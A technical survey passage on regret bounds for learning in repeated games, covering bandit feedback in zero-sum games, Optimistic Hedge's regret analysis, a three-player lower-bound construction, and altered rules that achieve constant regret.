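The method requires each player to see the expected loss of its action against the opponent's mixed strategy. If players see only outcomes, the losses can jump between 0 and 1 even when neither strategy changes, as they do in matching pennies at equilibrium. Wei and Luo left open whether players who see only outcomes could beat 1/√T.

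In the worst case they can't. If player 2 has only one action, player 1 faces an ordinary bandit problem with noisy losses, and the lower bound of order √(NT) applies. This is a sharp contrast with full information, under which *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (2026) keeps every player's regret bounded forever. But particular games can be much easier. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, show that if both players use Tsallis-INF, each one's regret is at most of order

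c_1 ln T + √(c_2 T),

where c_1 and c_2 depend on the game.

If the game's only equilibrium has each player using a single action, then c_2 = 0. Let q_t be the total probability that the two players put on other actions in round t, and let Δ be the smallest loss that a player suffers by deviating alone from the equilibrium. The sum of the regrets is then at least Δ Σ_t q_t. Because Tsallis-INF's second-order terms shrink with the probabilities of rare actions, the sum is also at most a constant times Σ_t √(N q_t / t), which is at most of order √(N ln T · Σ_t q_t). Together, the two bounds limit Σ_t q_t to order N ln T / Δ², and the regret to order N ln T / Δ. Ito and colleagues' precise bound uses a separate gap for each action. They prove that no algorithm can achieve a bound of lower order, even if it controls both players.

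In games with mixed equilibria, one version of c_2 is the total number of actions that the two players use at equilibrium, minus 2. Matching pennies has c_2 = 2, so the bound is still of order √T. Another version is small when each equilibrium strategy puts nearly all its probability on one action. In a two-action game of this kind, Ito and colleagues predict regret of order T^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. In 512 trials for each game length, they measured regret growing at close to this rate.

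### An opponent who follows no known rule

These fast rates rely on the other player running the same algorithm. Against an arbitrary opponent, regret of order √T is unavoidable, so recent work uses a less demanding measure called Nash regret, the amount by which the player's total loss exceeds T times the value v of the game. Nash regret never exceeds ordinary regret, because an equilibrium strategy loses at most v per round.

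A strict pure equilibrium is one in which each player uses a single action and would do strictly worse with any other. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that in games with such an equilibrium, Tsallis-INF has Nash regret of order ln T against any opponent. An opponent can confuse the player by deviating from its own equilibrium action, but each time it does, the player's equilibrium action loses less than v. If the opponent deviates C times, the confusion adds about √(C ln T) to the player's Nash regret, while the smaller losses reduce it by an amount proportional to C, so many deviations help the player.

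Strictness matters because the opponent then loses by deviating. Suppose player 1's first action has an expected loss of 0, and its second has an expected loss of 1 if the opponent plays its own second action and 0 otherwise. The value of the game is 0, and the opponent loses nothing by switching actions. If the opponent plays its second action with probability 1/√T and the observed losses are noisy, player 1 can't reliably tell its own two actions apart in T rounds, so it may choose the worse one often enough to lose an amount of order √T.

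This trick fails if player 1 can see the opponent's actions. Player 1 can then compare its own actions using only the rounds in which the opponent played its second action, where their expected losses differ by 1. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm that uses this extra information to achieve Nash regret of at most C(A) ln²(eT) in every finite zero-sum game, where C(A) depends only on the loss matrix. Maiti and colleagues proved a similar bound in 2025, but their result under bandit feedback covered only games with two actions per player.

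Zhang's algorithm estimates the matrix instead of a loss vector. It assumes the best possible outcome for any pair of actions it has rarely seen, which leads the player to try them. It then plays close to an equilibrium of the estimated game and adjusts its strategy after each action of the opponent. If the opponent favors some actions, these adjustments exploit the imbalance, and the gains offset the errors in the estimates. The bound is consistent with the √T worst case because C(A) is unbounded over all games.

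| What the player sees | Opponent | Game | Guarantee | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own outcome | Same algorithm | Unique pure equilibrium | Regret of order ln T | Ito and colleagues (2025) |
| Own outcome | Any | Strict pure equilibrium | Nash regret of order ln T | Ito and colleagues (2026) |
| Own outcome and opponent's action | Any | Any finite zero-sum game | Nash regret of order ln² T | Zhang |

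### Convergence of the current strategies

Under bandit feedback, where players see only the outcomes of their own actions, their current strategies are harder to bring close to equilibrium than their averages. The averages can reach a duality gap of order t^(−1/2) after t rounds. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that if the current strategies must keep improving, their expected gap can't shrink faster than t^(−1/3) in general. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 then takes a million rounds instead of 10,000. This is because players must keep trying bad actions to learn about the game, and each trial makes the current strategy worse, while occasional trials have little effect on the average.

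Seeing the opponent's actions removes this difference as well. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) reach the t^(−1/2) rate for the current strategies with high probability. Their players keep the same strategies for periods that double in length, and after each period they solve an estimated version of the game with a penalty that keeps every probability above zero. The penalty is necessary because players can't safely drop actions that look bad. In one of the paper's examples, where each player has three actions, the players can't tell how close a good pair of actions is to equilibrium without sometimes playing a pair whose duality gap is above 1.

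## Players who predict the next loss: Optimistic Hedge

Alternating play nearly cancels the second-order term, but only with two players. Optimistic Hedge reduces the term for any number of players who move at the same time. Each player guesses that its next loss vector will equal the last one and updates on this guess in advance. The second-order term then depends mainly on how wrong the guesses are.

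### Counting the last loss twice

Let L_{t−1}(i) be the total loss of action i through round t − 1, and set ℓ_0 = 0. Optimistic Hedge plays

x_t(i) ∝ exp(−η(L_{t−1}(i) + ℓ_{t−1}(i))).

Plain Hedge would leave out the last term. After round t, the true loss ℓ_t takes the place of the guess and also becomes the next guess, so the step from one round to the next is

x_{t+1}(i) ∝ x_t(i) exp(−η(2ℓ_t(i) − ℓ_{t−1}(i))).

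Suppose η = 1/4 and there are two actions. Action 1 loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, and action 2 never loses. Plain Hedge lowers the probability of action 1 from 0.5 to 0.438 in round 2 and leaves it there. Optimistic Hedge predicts that the loss will repeat, so it lowers the probability to 0.378 in round 2, as if action 1 had already lost twice. Because the loss does not repeat, it raises the probability to 0.438 in round 3.

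### A charge for surprise

Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2023), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games*, prove a regret bound for this rule that holds for any sequence of losses between 0 and 1. With the constants that Dagan and colleagues give for η ≤ 1/8, it is

R_T ≤ (ln N)/η + (2η/3) Σ_t Var_{x_t}(ℓ_t − ℓ_{t−1}) − (η/3) Σ_t Var_{x_t}(ℓ_{t−1}).

The proof follows the same total weight as the proof for plain Hedge, Φ_{t+1} = Σ_i exp(−η L_t(i)). Optimistic Hedge's probabilities already include the guess, so writing the weights before and after round t in terms of x_t gives

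Φ_{t+1}/Φ_t = Σ_i x_t(i) exp(−η(ℓ_t(i) − ℓ_{t−1}(i))) / Σ_i x_t(i) exp(η ℓ_{t−1}(i)).

For small η, the logarithm of an average of exponentials is about the mean of the exponents plus half their variance. Taking logarithms and rearranging therefore gives

⟨x_t, ℓ_t⟩ ≈ (1/η) ln(Φ_t/Φ_{t+1}) + (η/2) Var_{x_t}(ℓ_t − ℓ_{t−1}) − (η/2) Var_{x_t}(ℓ_{t−1}).

The logarithms sum over the rounds to at most the best action's total loss plus (ln N)/η, as before. The coefficients 2η/3 and η/3 are slightly worse than η/2 because they allow for approximation error.

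Each round adds about (η/2) Var_{x_t}(ℓ_t) to plain Hedge's regret bound, even if the losses never change. With Optimistic Hedge, the amount added depends only on how much the losses have changed since the previous round, and the bound also subtracts a term. This reduction has the same source as in alternating play, where a strategy does better on a loss vector if the player has already updated on it.

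Optimistic Hedge's regret bound has a positive term for the variance of the change in losses between rounds and a negative term for the variance of the losses themselves. Which term is larger depends on how fast the losses fluctuate. Suppose the difference between two actions' losses follows a small sine wave that advances by ω radians per round. The mean square of its change between rounds is 2 − 2cos ω times the mean square of the wave itself, so the two terms add up to η(1/2 − cos ω) times the variance of the losses. Dagan and colleagues derive this rule for any small periodic pattern in which every fixed action breaks even. The table gives the regret per round in units of η times the variance.

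| Period of the losses | Plain Hedge | Optimistic Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Very long | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 12 rounds | 0.5 | −0.37 |
| 6 rounds | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 rounds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 rounds | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Optimistic Hedge beats every fixed action if the period is longer than six rounds. If two actions take turns losing 1, its regret grows three times as fast as plain Hedge's. No way of predicting losses can help against every adversary, so any improvement in games must come from showing that the players' losses cannot fluctuate quickly. More exactly, if

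Σ_t Var_{x_t}(ℓ_t − ℓ_{t−1}) ≤ (1/2) Σ_t Var_{x_t}(ℓ_{t−1}) + B,

then the savings pay for everything except B, and the regret is at most (ln N)/η + (2/3)ηB. Most of the results for general-sum games consist of proving this inequality with a small B.

### Zero-sum games

Two plain Hedge players spiral away from the equilibrium of matching pennies. Near the equilibrium, Optimistic Hedge changes the players' log-odds of showing heads, p and q, by

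p_{t+1} = p_t − (η/2)(2q_t − q_{t−1}),  q_{t+1} = q_t + (η/2)(2p_t − p_{t−1}).

Solving these equations shows that p² + q² is multiplied by about 1 − η²/4 each round. With η = 0.1, the players still circle the equilibrium about once every 126 rounds, but each loop brings them about 15% closer to it instead of taking them 17% farther away.

In *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, Syrgkanis, Agarwal, Luo and Schapire bound the players' total regret using an older version of the variance bound. It measures the surprise in a round by the largest change in any entry of the loss vector, and it expresses the saving through the player's own movement, Σ_i |x_t(i) − x_{t−1}(i)|. For Optimistic Hedge,

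R_T ≤ (ln N)/η + η Σ_t (largest change in loss)² − (1/(4η)) Σ_t (own movement)².

The two versions are closely related because a player moves by an amount proportional to η times the spread of its losses.

With two players and losses between 0 and 1, no entry of player 1's loss vector can change between rounds by more than player 2's strategy does, and vice versa. So when the two regret bounds are added, the negative term for each player's movement offsets the positive term for the change in the other player's losses. If η ≤ 1/2, only the (ln N)/η terms and a small first-round term remain, which bounds the sum of the regrets independently of T. With m players, the same argument works for η = 1/(2(m − 1)) and gives a bound of about 2m(m − 1) ln N, even in general-sum games.

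Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, works out the best constants for zero-sum games. If the players have N_1 and N_2 actions, the losses lie between −1 and 1, and η = 1/2, the sum of the regrets is at most

2 ln(N_1 N_2) + 1.

For losses between 0 and 1, the corresponding bound is half as large, or about 5.1 when each player has ten actions. The average strategies are then within 0.01 of equilibrium after about 510 rounds, compared with 46,000 for plain Hedge.

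A small sum would not limit each player's regret if one player's regret could be very negative. In a zero-sum game, however, the sum itself is never negative. Tsuchiya uses this to limit the players' movement. With η slightly below 1/2, the savings exceed the charges, so

0 ≤ R_T^1 + R_T^2 ≤ constant − (positive coefficient) × (total squared movement).

The total squared movement of both players is therefore bounded no matter how many rounds they play, which limits how much each player's losses can change, and hence each player's regret. With losses between 0 and 1 and η = 1/(2√3), or about 0.29, neither regret exceeds 3√3 ln(N_1 N_2) + 1/√3, which is about 24.5 when each player has ten actions.

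Tsuchiya also shows that the bound on the sum is nearly exact. The proof uses a game in which each player has one action that is better than all their others by the same small margin, whatever the opponent does. Optimistic Hedge takes time to move probability to this action, and over a long game the two players' regrets come to almost (ln N_1)/η and (ln N_2)/η. At η = 1/2, the sum is 2 ln(N_1 N_2) minus an amount that vanishes as T grows. The lower bound is specific to Optimistic Hedge, since a player who always picks the action with the lowest total loss so far has only constant regret in this game.

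The upper and lower bounds are further apart for the individual regrets. If the learning rates favor player 1 as much as possible, Tsuchiya's upper bound for player 1 is ln N_1 + ln N_2 + 1/2, while the lower bound is about ln N_1.

Players who know each other's number of actions can use different learning rates, which lowers Tsuchiya's bound on the sum of their regrets to about 4√(ln N_1 · ln N_2). With losses between −1 and 1, if one player has ten actions and the other has a million, the precise bound falls from 33 to 24. The player with ten actions uses a rate of about 0.21, and the other uses about 1.17.

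The same bound also shows that the players' current strategies can converge quickly. In a method that Tsuchiya takes from Cai and colleagues, each player runs Optimistic Hedge in the background and plays the average of the strategies it has produced so far. Losses are linear in the opponent's strategy, so a player can recover the loss vector for the opponent's background strategy in round t by multiplying the observed loss vector by t and subtracting all the earlier recovered vectors. The strategies played in round t then have a duality gap of order ln(N_1 N_2)/t.

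A learning rate η near 1/2 is risky against an opponent who follows a different rule. If an adversary alternates the loss between two actions, the regret grows by about 3η/8 per round. Syrgkanis and colleagues therefore add a safeguard that tracks the total squared change in the losses. When the total passes a limit, the safeguard lowers the learning rate and doubles the limit. This keeps the regret at order √T against any opponent, up to logarithmic factors, and preserves the fast rates when all players follow the rule.

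### From T^(1/4) to ln T in general-sum games

In a general-sum game, the sum of the regrets can be negative without limit. In the earlier example where two players alternate between two good outcomes, both regrets fall in proportion to T. A constant bound on the sum then does little to limit any one player's regret, which could grow as fast as the others' regrets fall. Convergence to a coarse correlated equilibrium therefore requires a separate bound on each player's regret.

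The simplest such bound uses only the fact that players move slowly. Under Optimistic Hedge, a player's strategy moves by at most 2η per round. A loss vector changes by at most the combined movement of the other m − 1 players, which is 2η(m − 1). The surprise terms therefore add at most η · 4η²(m − 1)² per round, and

R_T ≤ (ln N)/η + 4(m − 1)² η³ T.

Choosing η = 1/(√(m − 1) T^(1/4)) makes the bound (ln N + 4) √(m − 1) T^(1/4). For two players with ten actions each and 10,000 rounds, this is about 63, compared with a worst-case bound of 107 for plain Hedge.

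This argument throws away the saving. Chen and Peng use part of it to reach T^(1/6) for two players. They first show that a player running Optimistic Hedge can't move much unless its losses keep changing. If z_t is the largest change in player 1's losses in round t, player 1's total squared movement is at most of order ln N + η Σ_t z_t. This movement causes player 2's surprises. But z_t can be large only if player 2 also moved, and player 2's movement brings it a saving of at least z_t²/(4η). Apart from constants, each round therefore adds at most

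η² z_t − z_t²/(4η)

to player 2's regret. This expression is never larger than η⁵, whatever z_t is. The total is of order (ln N)/η + η⁵T, and η = (ln N / T)^(1/6) gives regret of order (ln N)^(5/6) T^(1/6). Plain Hedge, by contrast, can't guarantee less than order √T even with two actions per player.

Daskalakis and colleagues replaced the power of T in the regret bound with a power of log T by studying higher-order differences of the losses. The first difference is ℓ_{t+1} − ℓ_t, the second difference is the change in the first difference, and so on. If all players run Optimistic Hedge, these differences shrink as the order increases, because a player's log-odds are η times a sum of past losses, so each further difference adds another factor of η. The differences of order h are at most about (mη)^h, multiplied by a factor that grows like a power of h^h.

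This rules out large, fast fluctuations. Taking differences between successive rounds of a wave with a period of four rounds multiplies its size by √2 each time. If the result is tiny after about ln T repetitions, the original wave must be even smaller.

To turn this into the inequality between surprise and variance, Daskalakis and colleagues work backward from high orders to low ones. Let S_h be the sum of the squared differences of order h for one repeating sequence of numbers. Splitting the sequence into waves and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

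S_1² ≤ S_0 · S_2.

If S_2 is at most a small fraction α of S_1, then S_1 is at most the same fraction of S_0. The proof starts at order ln T, where the differences are negligible, and repeats this step down to the losses themselves. It must also handle the changing probabilities in the variance. Each step weakens the bound slightly, so the learning rate must be as small as order 1/(m ln⁴ T), and the regret bound is of order m ln N ln⁴ T.

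Ha improves this to √m ln N ln T with a learning rate of order 1/(√m ln T). To avoid variances whose weights change from round to round, Ha builds the weights into the sequence itself, using the quantities

√(x_t(a) x_t(b)) · (ℓ_{t−1}(a) − ℓ_{t−1}(b))

for every pair of actions a and b. The squares of these quantities add up to exactly Var_{x_t}(ℓ_{t−1}). Their differences of order k are at most of order (C√m η)^k k!, for some constant C. Ha then compares a single high order with the first order directly, which avoids the losses from working through all the orders in between. The slow waves in the sequence have small first differences, and each further difference makes the fast waves relatively larger. At the best k, which is about 1/(√m η), the bound is exponentially small and leaves

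R_T ≤ (ln N)/η + C + CηT exp(−c/(√m η)),

where C and c are fixed constants. The last term still grows with T, but a learning rate of order 1/(√m ln T) keeps it bounded.

Dagan and colleagues give a shorter proof of the same rate. They show that over a window of order ln T rounds, each loss is almost exactly a polynomial in time whose degree is about the logarithm of T. Such a polynomial can't change quickly throughout the middle of a window much longer than its degree. Their learning rate is 1/(8704 √m ln T). For three players with ten actions each, this learning rate makes the regret bound larger than T for more than 400,000 rounds, so the bound describes how regret grows in very long games but doesn't predict the regret in ordinary ones.

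### A bound that does not depend on T

The term with T remains in Ha's logarithmic bound because the high-order differences are small but not zero, so a small error enters in every round. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, removes this error by finding an exact relation between the differences. For some order K, the difference of order K equals a combination of the lower ones,

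Δ^K = c_{K−1} η Δ^(K−1) + … + c_1 η^(K−1) Δ^1 + c_0 η^K Δ^0,

where Δ^k stands for a difference of order k, taken at a suitable round. The coefficients vary over time but never exceed a fixed limit. Because each one comes with a power of η, a sequence that satisfies the relation can only fluctuate slowly when η is small enough. The inequality between surprise and variance then holds with a B that does not depend on T.

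To prove that such a K exists, Ha describes the state of the game by the square roots of all the players' probabilities and their latest losses. One round of play is then a smooth function of the state, and so is each difference after division by the right power of η. A theorem of Frisch (1967) implies that in an infinite list of such functions, all the later ones are combinations of finitely many early ones. For every η up to some limit η*, this gives

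R_T ≤ (ln N)/η + C*η

for every player and every T. Both η* and C* depend only on the numbers of players and actions.

Frisch's theorem proves that the list of early functions is finite but doesn't give its length. The proof therefore gives no value for η* or C*, and the regret bound could be enormous even in a small game. Dagan and colleagues find that Optimistic Hedge can guarantee regret that is both independent of T and polynomial in the size of the game when there are two players, but not when there are three.

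### Two players and the feedback loop

With two players, there is a constant c such that for every η ≤ c/N, each player's regret is at most

(ln N)/η + η

at every T. The rate η = c/N depends on neither the game nor its length, and it gives regret of order N ln N.

To prove this, Dagan and colleagues divide the game into overlapping windows of 3W rounds. They first suppose that player 2's losses stay fixed during a window. Each of player 2's weights then changes exponentially, and the loss of each of player 1's actions is a ratio of two sums of N exponentials. The denominator has little effect, and a sum of N exponentials can cross zero at most N − 1 times, so it can't keep fluctuating quickly throughout a window much longer than N rounds. A theorem of Borwein and Erdélyi limits the squared changes per round in the middle third of the window, which sum to at most about (2N/W)² times the sum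 of the squares over the whole window. If W is a large enough multiple of N, the surprise is therefore a small fraction of the variance.

In the real game, player 2's losses do change, but only when player 1 moves. Player 1 moves only when its own losses differ across the actions it plays. If v_t is the standard deviation of player 1's losses under x_t, then

change in player 2's losses ≤ player 1's movement ≤ 3η(v_t + v_{t−1}).

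The error from holding player 2's losses fixed is thus at most player 1's variance times a factor of order η⁴N²W². With η = c/N and W proportional to N, this factor is a small constant. Player 1's saving is proportional to the same variance, so it can offset the error. The total surprise is at most 1/2 plus 1/64 of the total variance.

For a given learning rate, no proof can improve this upper bound by more than a small constant, because Optimistic Hedge's regret approaches at least (ln N)/η − 1 when one action always loses 0 and all the others always lose 1. This example doesn't rule out a better result for two players at a higher learning rate. Ignoring constants, N ln N is smaller than Ha's logarithmic bound only once ln T exceeds N, which takes about 22,000 rounds with ten actions and e^100 with a hundred.

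| Source | Players | Learning rate, up to constants | Each player's regret, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrgkanis and colleagues | Any m | 1/(√m T^(1/4)) | √m ln N · T^(1/4) |
| Chen and Peng | 2 | (ln N / T)^(1/6) | (ln N)^(5/6) T^(1/6) |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | Any m | 1/(m ln⁴ T) | m ln N ln⁴ T |
| Ha, logarithmic bound | Any m | 1/(√m ln T) | √m ln N ln T |
| Ha, bound without T | Any m | Unknown function of m and N | Unknown function of m and N |
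| Dagan and colleagues | 2 | 1/N | N ln N |

This argument fails with a third player, because player 2's losses then also change when player 3 moves. Player 3 may move because of its own losses while player 1's losses hardly vary, so the reduction in player 1's regret bound can't offset the resulting errors in player 2's predictions.

### An observer who always reacts too late

Dagan and colleagues turn this weakness into a game. Players 1 and 2 play against each other and ignore player 3, the observer, whose losses depend only on what player 1 does. The observer has two kinds of action, which we can treat as two actions, + and −. In round t, action + loses (1 − f_t)/2 and action − loses (1 + f_t)/2, so f_t is the advantage of action +. Players 1 and 2 produce an advantage that repeats every four rounds:

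α, 0, −α, 0.

Each fixed action loses exactly 2 over the four rounds, because its good round and its bad round cancel. The observer's log-odds in favor of action + are η times the sum of all past advantages, with the latest one counted twice. If the observer starts with equal probabilities, one period looks like this:

| Round | Advantage of + | Log-odds of + | Observer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
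| 1 | α | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2ηα | 1/2 |
| 3 | −α | ηα | about 1/2 + ηα²/4 |
| 4 | 0 | −ηα | 1/2 |

After action + does well in round 1, the observer favors it most in round 2, when the choice makes no difference. The observer still favors + in round 3, when + is the worse action. By the next round in which + is better, the log-odds have returned to zero. The observer therefore loses about 2 + ηα²/4 over each four-round period, and its regret grows by ηα²/4 per period. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.4, the regret is about 10 after 10,000 rounds.

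The variance bound also explains this number. The advantage changes by α in every round but is nonzero in only half of them, so the prediction errors have twice the total variance of the losses. Plain Hedge would have the same regret against this pattern, because when the losses repeat every four rounds, the prediction helps as often as it hurts.

### Doubling the speed of a cycle

Two players with a small learning rate η can't directly produce a cycle that repeats every four rounds. Their strategies change by at most order η per round, so any cycle between them takes at least order 1/η rounds. Dagan and colleagues therefore use a slow cycle to drive one twice as fast, which drives another twice as fast again, and so on until the period is four rounds.

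The actions of players 1 and 2 come in blocks of eight. The actions in a block correspond to the corners and edge midpoints of a square centered at zero. Each block has a score, which is a point z in the plane. The players choose the action at point w with probability proportional to exp(w · z), so actions in the direction of z are more likely. When z goes once around a small circle, each action's probability rises and falls once.

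Let z have distance a from the center and angle θ. The actions at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have weights exp(a cos θ) and exp(−a cos θ). One rises as the other falls, and their sum is about

2 + a² cos² θ,

which rises and falls twice per turn. For the actions at (0, 1) and (0, −1), the sum is about 2 + a² sin² θ. The difference between the two sums is a² cos 2θ. A similar combination of the four corners gives a² sin 2θ. Together these describe a point that goes around a circle of radius a² at twice the speed.

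The losses in the next block depend on the previous block through exactly these two combinations, so its score also turns twice as fast. A weak additional loss pulls each later block's score back toward the center, since small errors would otherwise accumulate and shift the circle. The first block doesn't need another block to keep its score turning, because its own losses push the score almost at right angles to its current direction, with a slight outward push that offsets Optimistic Hedge's tendency to spiral inward. Most of the proof shows that the blocks settle into an exact cycle from the usual start with equal probabilities.

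Each halving of the period costs eight actions, so N actions allow about N/8 halvings. The first block's period must be at least 16πN/η in the proof, and the last must be 4. This is possible whenever η is at least 16πN · 2^(−N/8), and the observer's regret then grows in proportion to T. If η is smaller than that, a game with constant losses is enough, because the regret approaches at least (ln N)/η − 1. Hence for every η up to 1/100 and every N above about 50, some three-player game gives a player regret of at least

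2^(N/8) ln N / (16πN) − 1.

With 400 actions, this is more than 300 billion. Adding pairs of players allows more blocks, which raises the bound to 2^Ω(mN), or 2 to a power that grows at least in proportion to mN.

One player's regret can grow even when the sum of the regrets is bounded above, as the observer's does here. By the argument of Syrgkanis and colleagues, the sum for all three players has a constant upper bound at these learning rates, so the combined regret of players 1 and 2 must fall at least as fast as the observer's rises. This fits the wave rule, since most of those two players' blocks turn slowly enough for prediction to produce negative regret.

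### How the barrier fits with the upper bounds

Regret that grows in proportion to T is consistent with both of Ha's results, because Ha's bound without T applies only to learning rates below η*, whose dependence on the size of the game was unknown. The three-player construction shows that for large N, η* must be below 16πN · 2^(−N/8). At such a low rate, the term (ln N)/η is exponentially large in N. So although Ha proved that the regret bound is finite for every game, it can't be polynomial in N with three or more players.

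At a fixed learning rate, the term ηT exp(−c/(√m η)) in the logarithmic bound allows regret proportional to T. The observer's regret fits within this term because the pattern it sees is extremely weak. Each block's circle has a radius of the order of the square of the previous one, so a radius of a in the first block becomes about a² in the second, a⁴ in the third and a^(2^(k−1)) in block k. The number of doublings must grow as η falls, so the last radius is exponentially small in N/η. When η is of order 1/ln T, as in Ha's logarithmic bound, such a quantity is a negative power of T. If the constant in the learning rate is small enough, its sum over all T rounds is still negligible.

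At η = 1/100, the construction needs 153 actions, grouped into 19 blocks with one left over. The first block takes about a million rounds per turn. Even if its radius were 1/2, which is larger than the proof is likely to allow, the last block's radius would be of order (1/2)^262,144, or about 10^(−79,000). The observer's regret would then take more than 10^(150,000) rounds to grow by 1, which is too slow for any simulation of ordinary length to detect.

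The barrier therefore concerns guarantees for all T at once. A player who knows roughly how long the game will last can choose η of order 1/(√m ln T) and use the logarithmic bound, which depends on N only through ln N. With three players and 400 actions, this bound stays below the exponential one until T has more than a million digits, even with Dagan and colleagues' large explicit constant. All these results assume that the players share one fixed learning rate and see their exact expected losses. If they saw only the losses from sampled actions, the last loss would be a poor prediction of the next.

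## Altered learning rules with regret that never grows

With three or more players, several altered rules can keep regret below a limit that is both independent of T and polynomial in the size of the game, which Optimistic Hedge can't do. The earliest changes which losses a player updates on, but its guarantee covers only some of the rounds.

### Updating on the current round's losses

Piliouras, Sim and Skoulakis (2021), in *Beyond Time-Average Convergence*, propose clairvoyant multiplicative weights. In round t, each player uses

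x_t(i) ∝ x_{t−1}(i) exp(−η ℓ_t(i)),

where ℓ_t is the loss vector of round t itself. Plain Hedge would use ℓ_{t−1}, the last one it has seen. Since ℓ_t depends on the other players' new strategies, the players have to find all their strategies together. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a solution exists.

Every player is now scored on its losses after updating on them, as happens for half of the scores in alternating play. As in that case, the second-order term subtracts KL(x_t, x_{t−1})/η from the regret bound each round, whereas plain Hedge's adds about the same amount. Summing over the rounds from a uniform start gives R_T ≤ (ln N)/η for any number of players. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, the sum of the squared log-odds, p² + q², is divided each round by 1 + η²/4, exactly the factor by which plain Hedge multiplies it.

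The bound holds for any η and approaches zero as η grows without limit, but finding the solution then becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. For losses between 0 and 1 and η below 1/(m − 1), the players can find the solution by repetition. They start from any guess at the joint strategies, apply the update to the losses that this guess produces, and use the result as the next guess. Piliouras and colleagues show that each repetition multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most η(m − 1), so the guesses converge quickly to a single solution.

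The players don't need to know the game for this, because they can play each guess as a real round and observe the losses. Each player holds a reference strategy fixed for a block of order ln T rounds while the guesses settle, then moves the reference strategy and starts the next block. The regret bound covers only one round per block, when the players use the settled strategies.

With three players, ten actions and η = 1/4, each repetition halves the error, and the regret over the selected rounds is at most about 9.2. If a block lasts log₂ T rounds, a game of a million rounds contains about 50,000 selected ones. If we ignore the small errors left in the guesses, these rounds form a coarse correlated equilibrium to within about 0.0002, compared with 0.001 for plain Hedge over the whole game. Someone who only wants to compute an equilibrium can discard the other rounds, but a player whose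 losses count in every round can't. The rule also has no guarantee against opponents who don't follow it.

### When a player is too far ahead

Optimistic Hedge's regret bound subtracts a term that grows with the player's own movement. In zero-sum games, this term limits the players' total movement, but only because their regrets can't add up to less than zero. In general-sum games, the sum can be negative. If one player's regret is −1,000, the bound allows that player to move a great deal. This movement makes the other players' losses harder to predict, so their regret can grow.

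In 2022, Farina, Anagnostides and colleagues removed the obstacle by "lifting" the strategy space. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *Constant Regret in General Games via Higher-Order Optimism*, explain the idea in a few lines. Let r_t(i) again be the regret that round t adds against action i. The learner chooses a point λ_t x_t, where the mass λ_t lies between 0 and 1, but it still plays x_t. The average of r_t under x_t is zero, so the lifted point gains exactly nothing in any round, whatever its mass. The comparison point may be any fraction of any fixed action, including a fraction of zero. The best of these gains

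max(0, R_T).

The regret in the lifted problem is therefore the positive part of the real regret. Because the lifted regret is never negative, a bound on it always limits the player's movement too. Farina and colleagues' rule has regret of order mN ln T.

Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina (2025) instead kept the update of Optimistic Hedge and changed its learning rate. According to Soleymani and Piliouras, their method, Cautious Optimism, lowers a player's learning rate when its regret becomes too negative, and can raise it again later. A player who is far ahead then changes its strategy less and disturbs the others less. The regret is of order m ln² N ln T, which replaces the factor N with ln² N. For a thousand actions, this factor is about 48 instead of 1,000.

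The two methods overlap because, in later lifted rules, the mass λ_t also controls how quickly the learner reacts. This mass is small when the learner has done much better than every fixed action, so lifting also slows the leader.

### Repeated differences without the oscillation

Both of those regret bounds still grow like ln T. Two rules from 2026 remove this growth by combining lifting with a better prediction.

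Optimistic Hedge's prediction error is the difference between two successive loss vectors. If a learner instead predicts by extending a straight line through the last two vectors, its error is the difference between two successive differences. The new rules use these repeated differences to make predictions, while Daskalakis and colleagues used them only in their proof.

Repeated differencing amplifies rapid fluctuations in the losses. If a sequence alternates between 1 and −1, its successive differences alternate between 2 and −2, and each further round of differencing doubles their size. After m rounds, the swings are 2^m times their original size, or 1,024 times with ten players.

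ECHO-OFTRL, the rule in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games*, avoids this with a cascade of m moving averages. The first stage predicts the regret vector r_t by an average of its past values, in which each value counts 1 − 1/m times as much as the one after it. Each later stage applies the same average to the errors of the stage before it, and the prediction is the sum of all m averages. An alternating sequence grows by a factor of only 2/(2 − 1/m) per stage, and the whole cascade amplifies no wave by more than a factor of e, about 2.72. For ten players, the largest amplification is 1.67.

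Smoothing makes the prediction less effective at removing slow waves, which is what the prediction is for. If a wave advances by a small angle ω per round, each stage multiplies its amplitude by about mω, whereas plain differencing would multiply it by ω. The learning rate must therefore be low enough that the players' losses change little over m rounds.

The resulting bound is independent of T and polynomial in m and ln N, but its constants are enormous:

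2^112 · m^21 · (1 + ln(N + 1))⁴.

This limits the sum of all the players' positive regrets. For three players with ten actions each, the limit is about 7 × 10^45, and the learning rate in the theorem is about 10^(−43). At that rate the players would stay almost exactly at their uniform starting strategies in any game of realistic length. Nobody tried to optimize these numbers. The theorem matters because it shows that constant regret is possible in every finite game.

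### Why the number of players sets the order

The second rule, HOOD ("higher-order optimism with discounting"), uses m + 1 differences. Abbadi and colleagues write its prediction as a single formula combining the last m + 1 regret vectors and predictions. Algebraically, this is the ECHO cascade with one extra stage and a slightly longer memory. The better bound comes from a different way of penalizing lifted strategies and from a more direct proof.

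The proof traces each change in a player's losses to its cause. Suppose player 1's losses change because player 2 moved. Player 2 moved in response to its own regrets, with a strength at most proportional to η. The next difference applies either to this strength of response or to player 2's regrets. If the strength of response changed, the negative movement terms in the regret bound offset the result. If the regrets changed, some player's move must have caused that change.

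If that player already appears in the chain, the movement terms cover this case too. Only a player new to the chain leaves a term uncovered, and that term has another factor of η. There are only m players to add, so m + 1 differences are enough.

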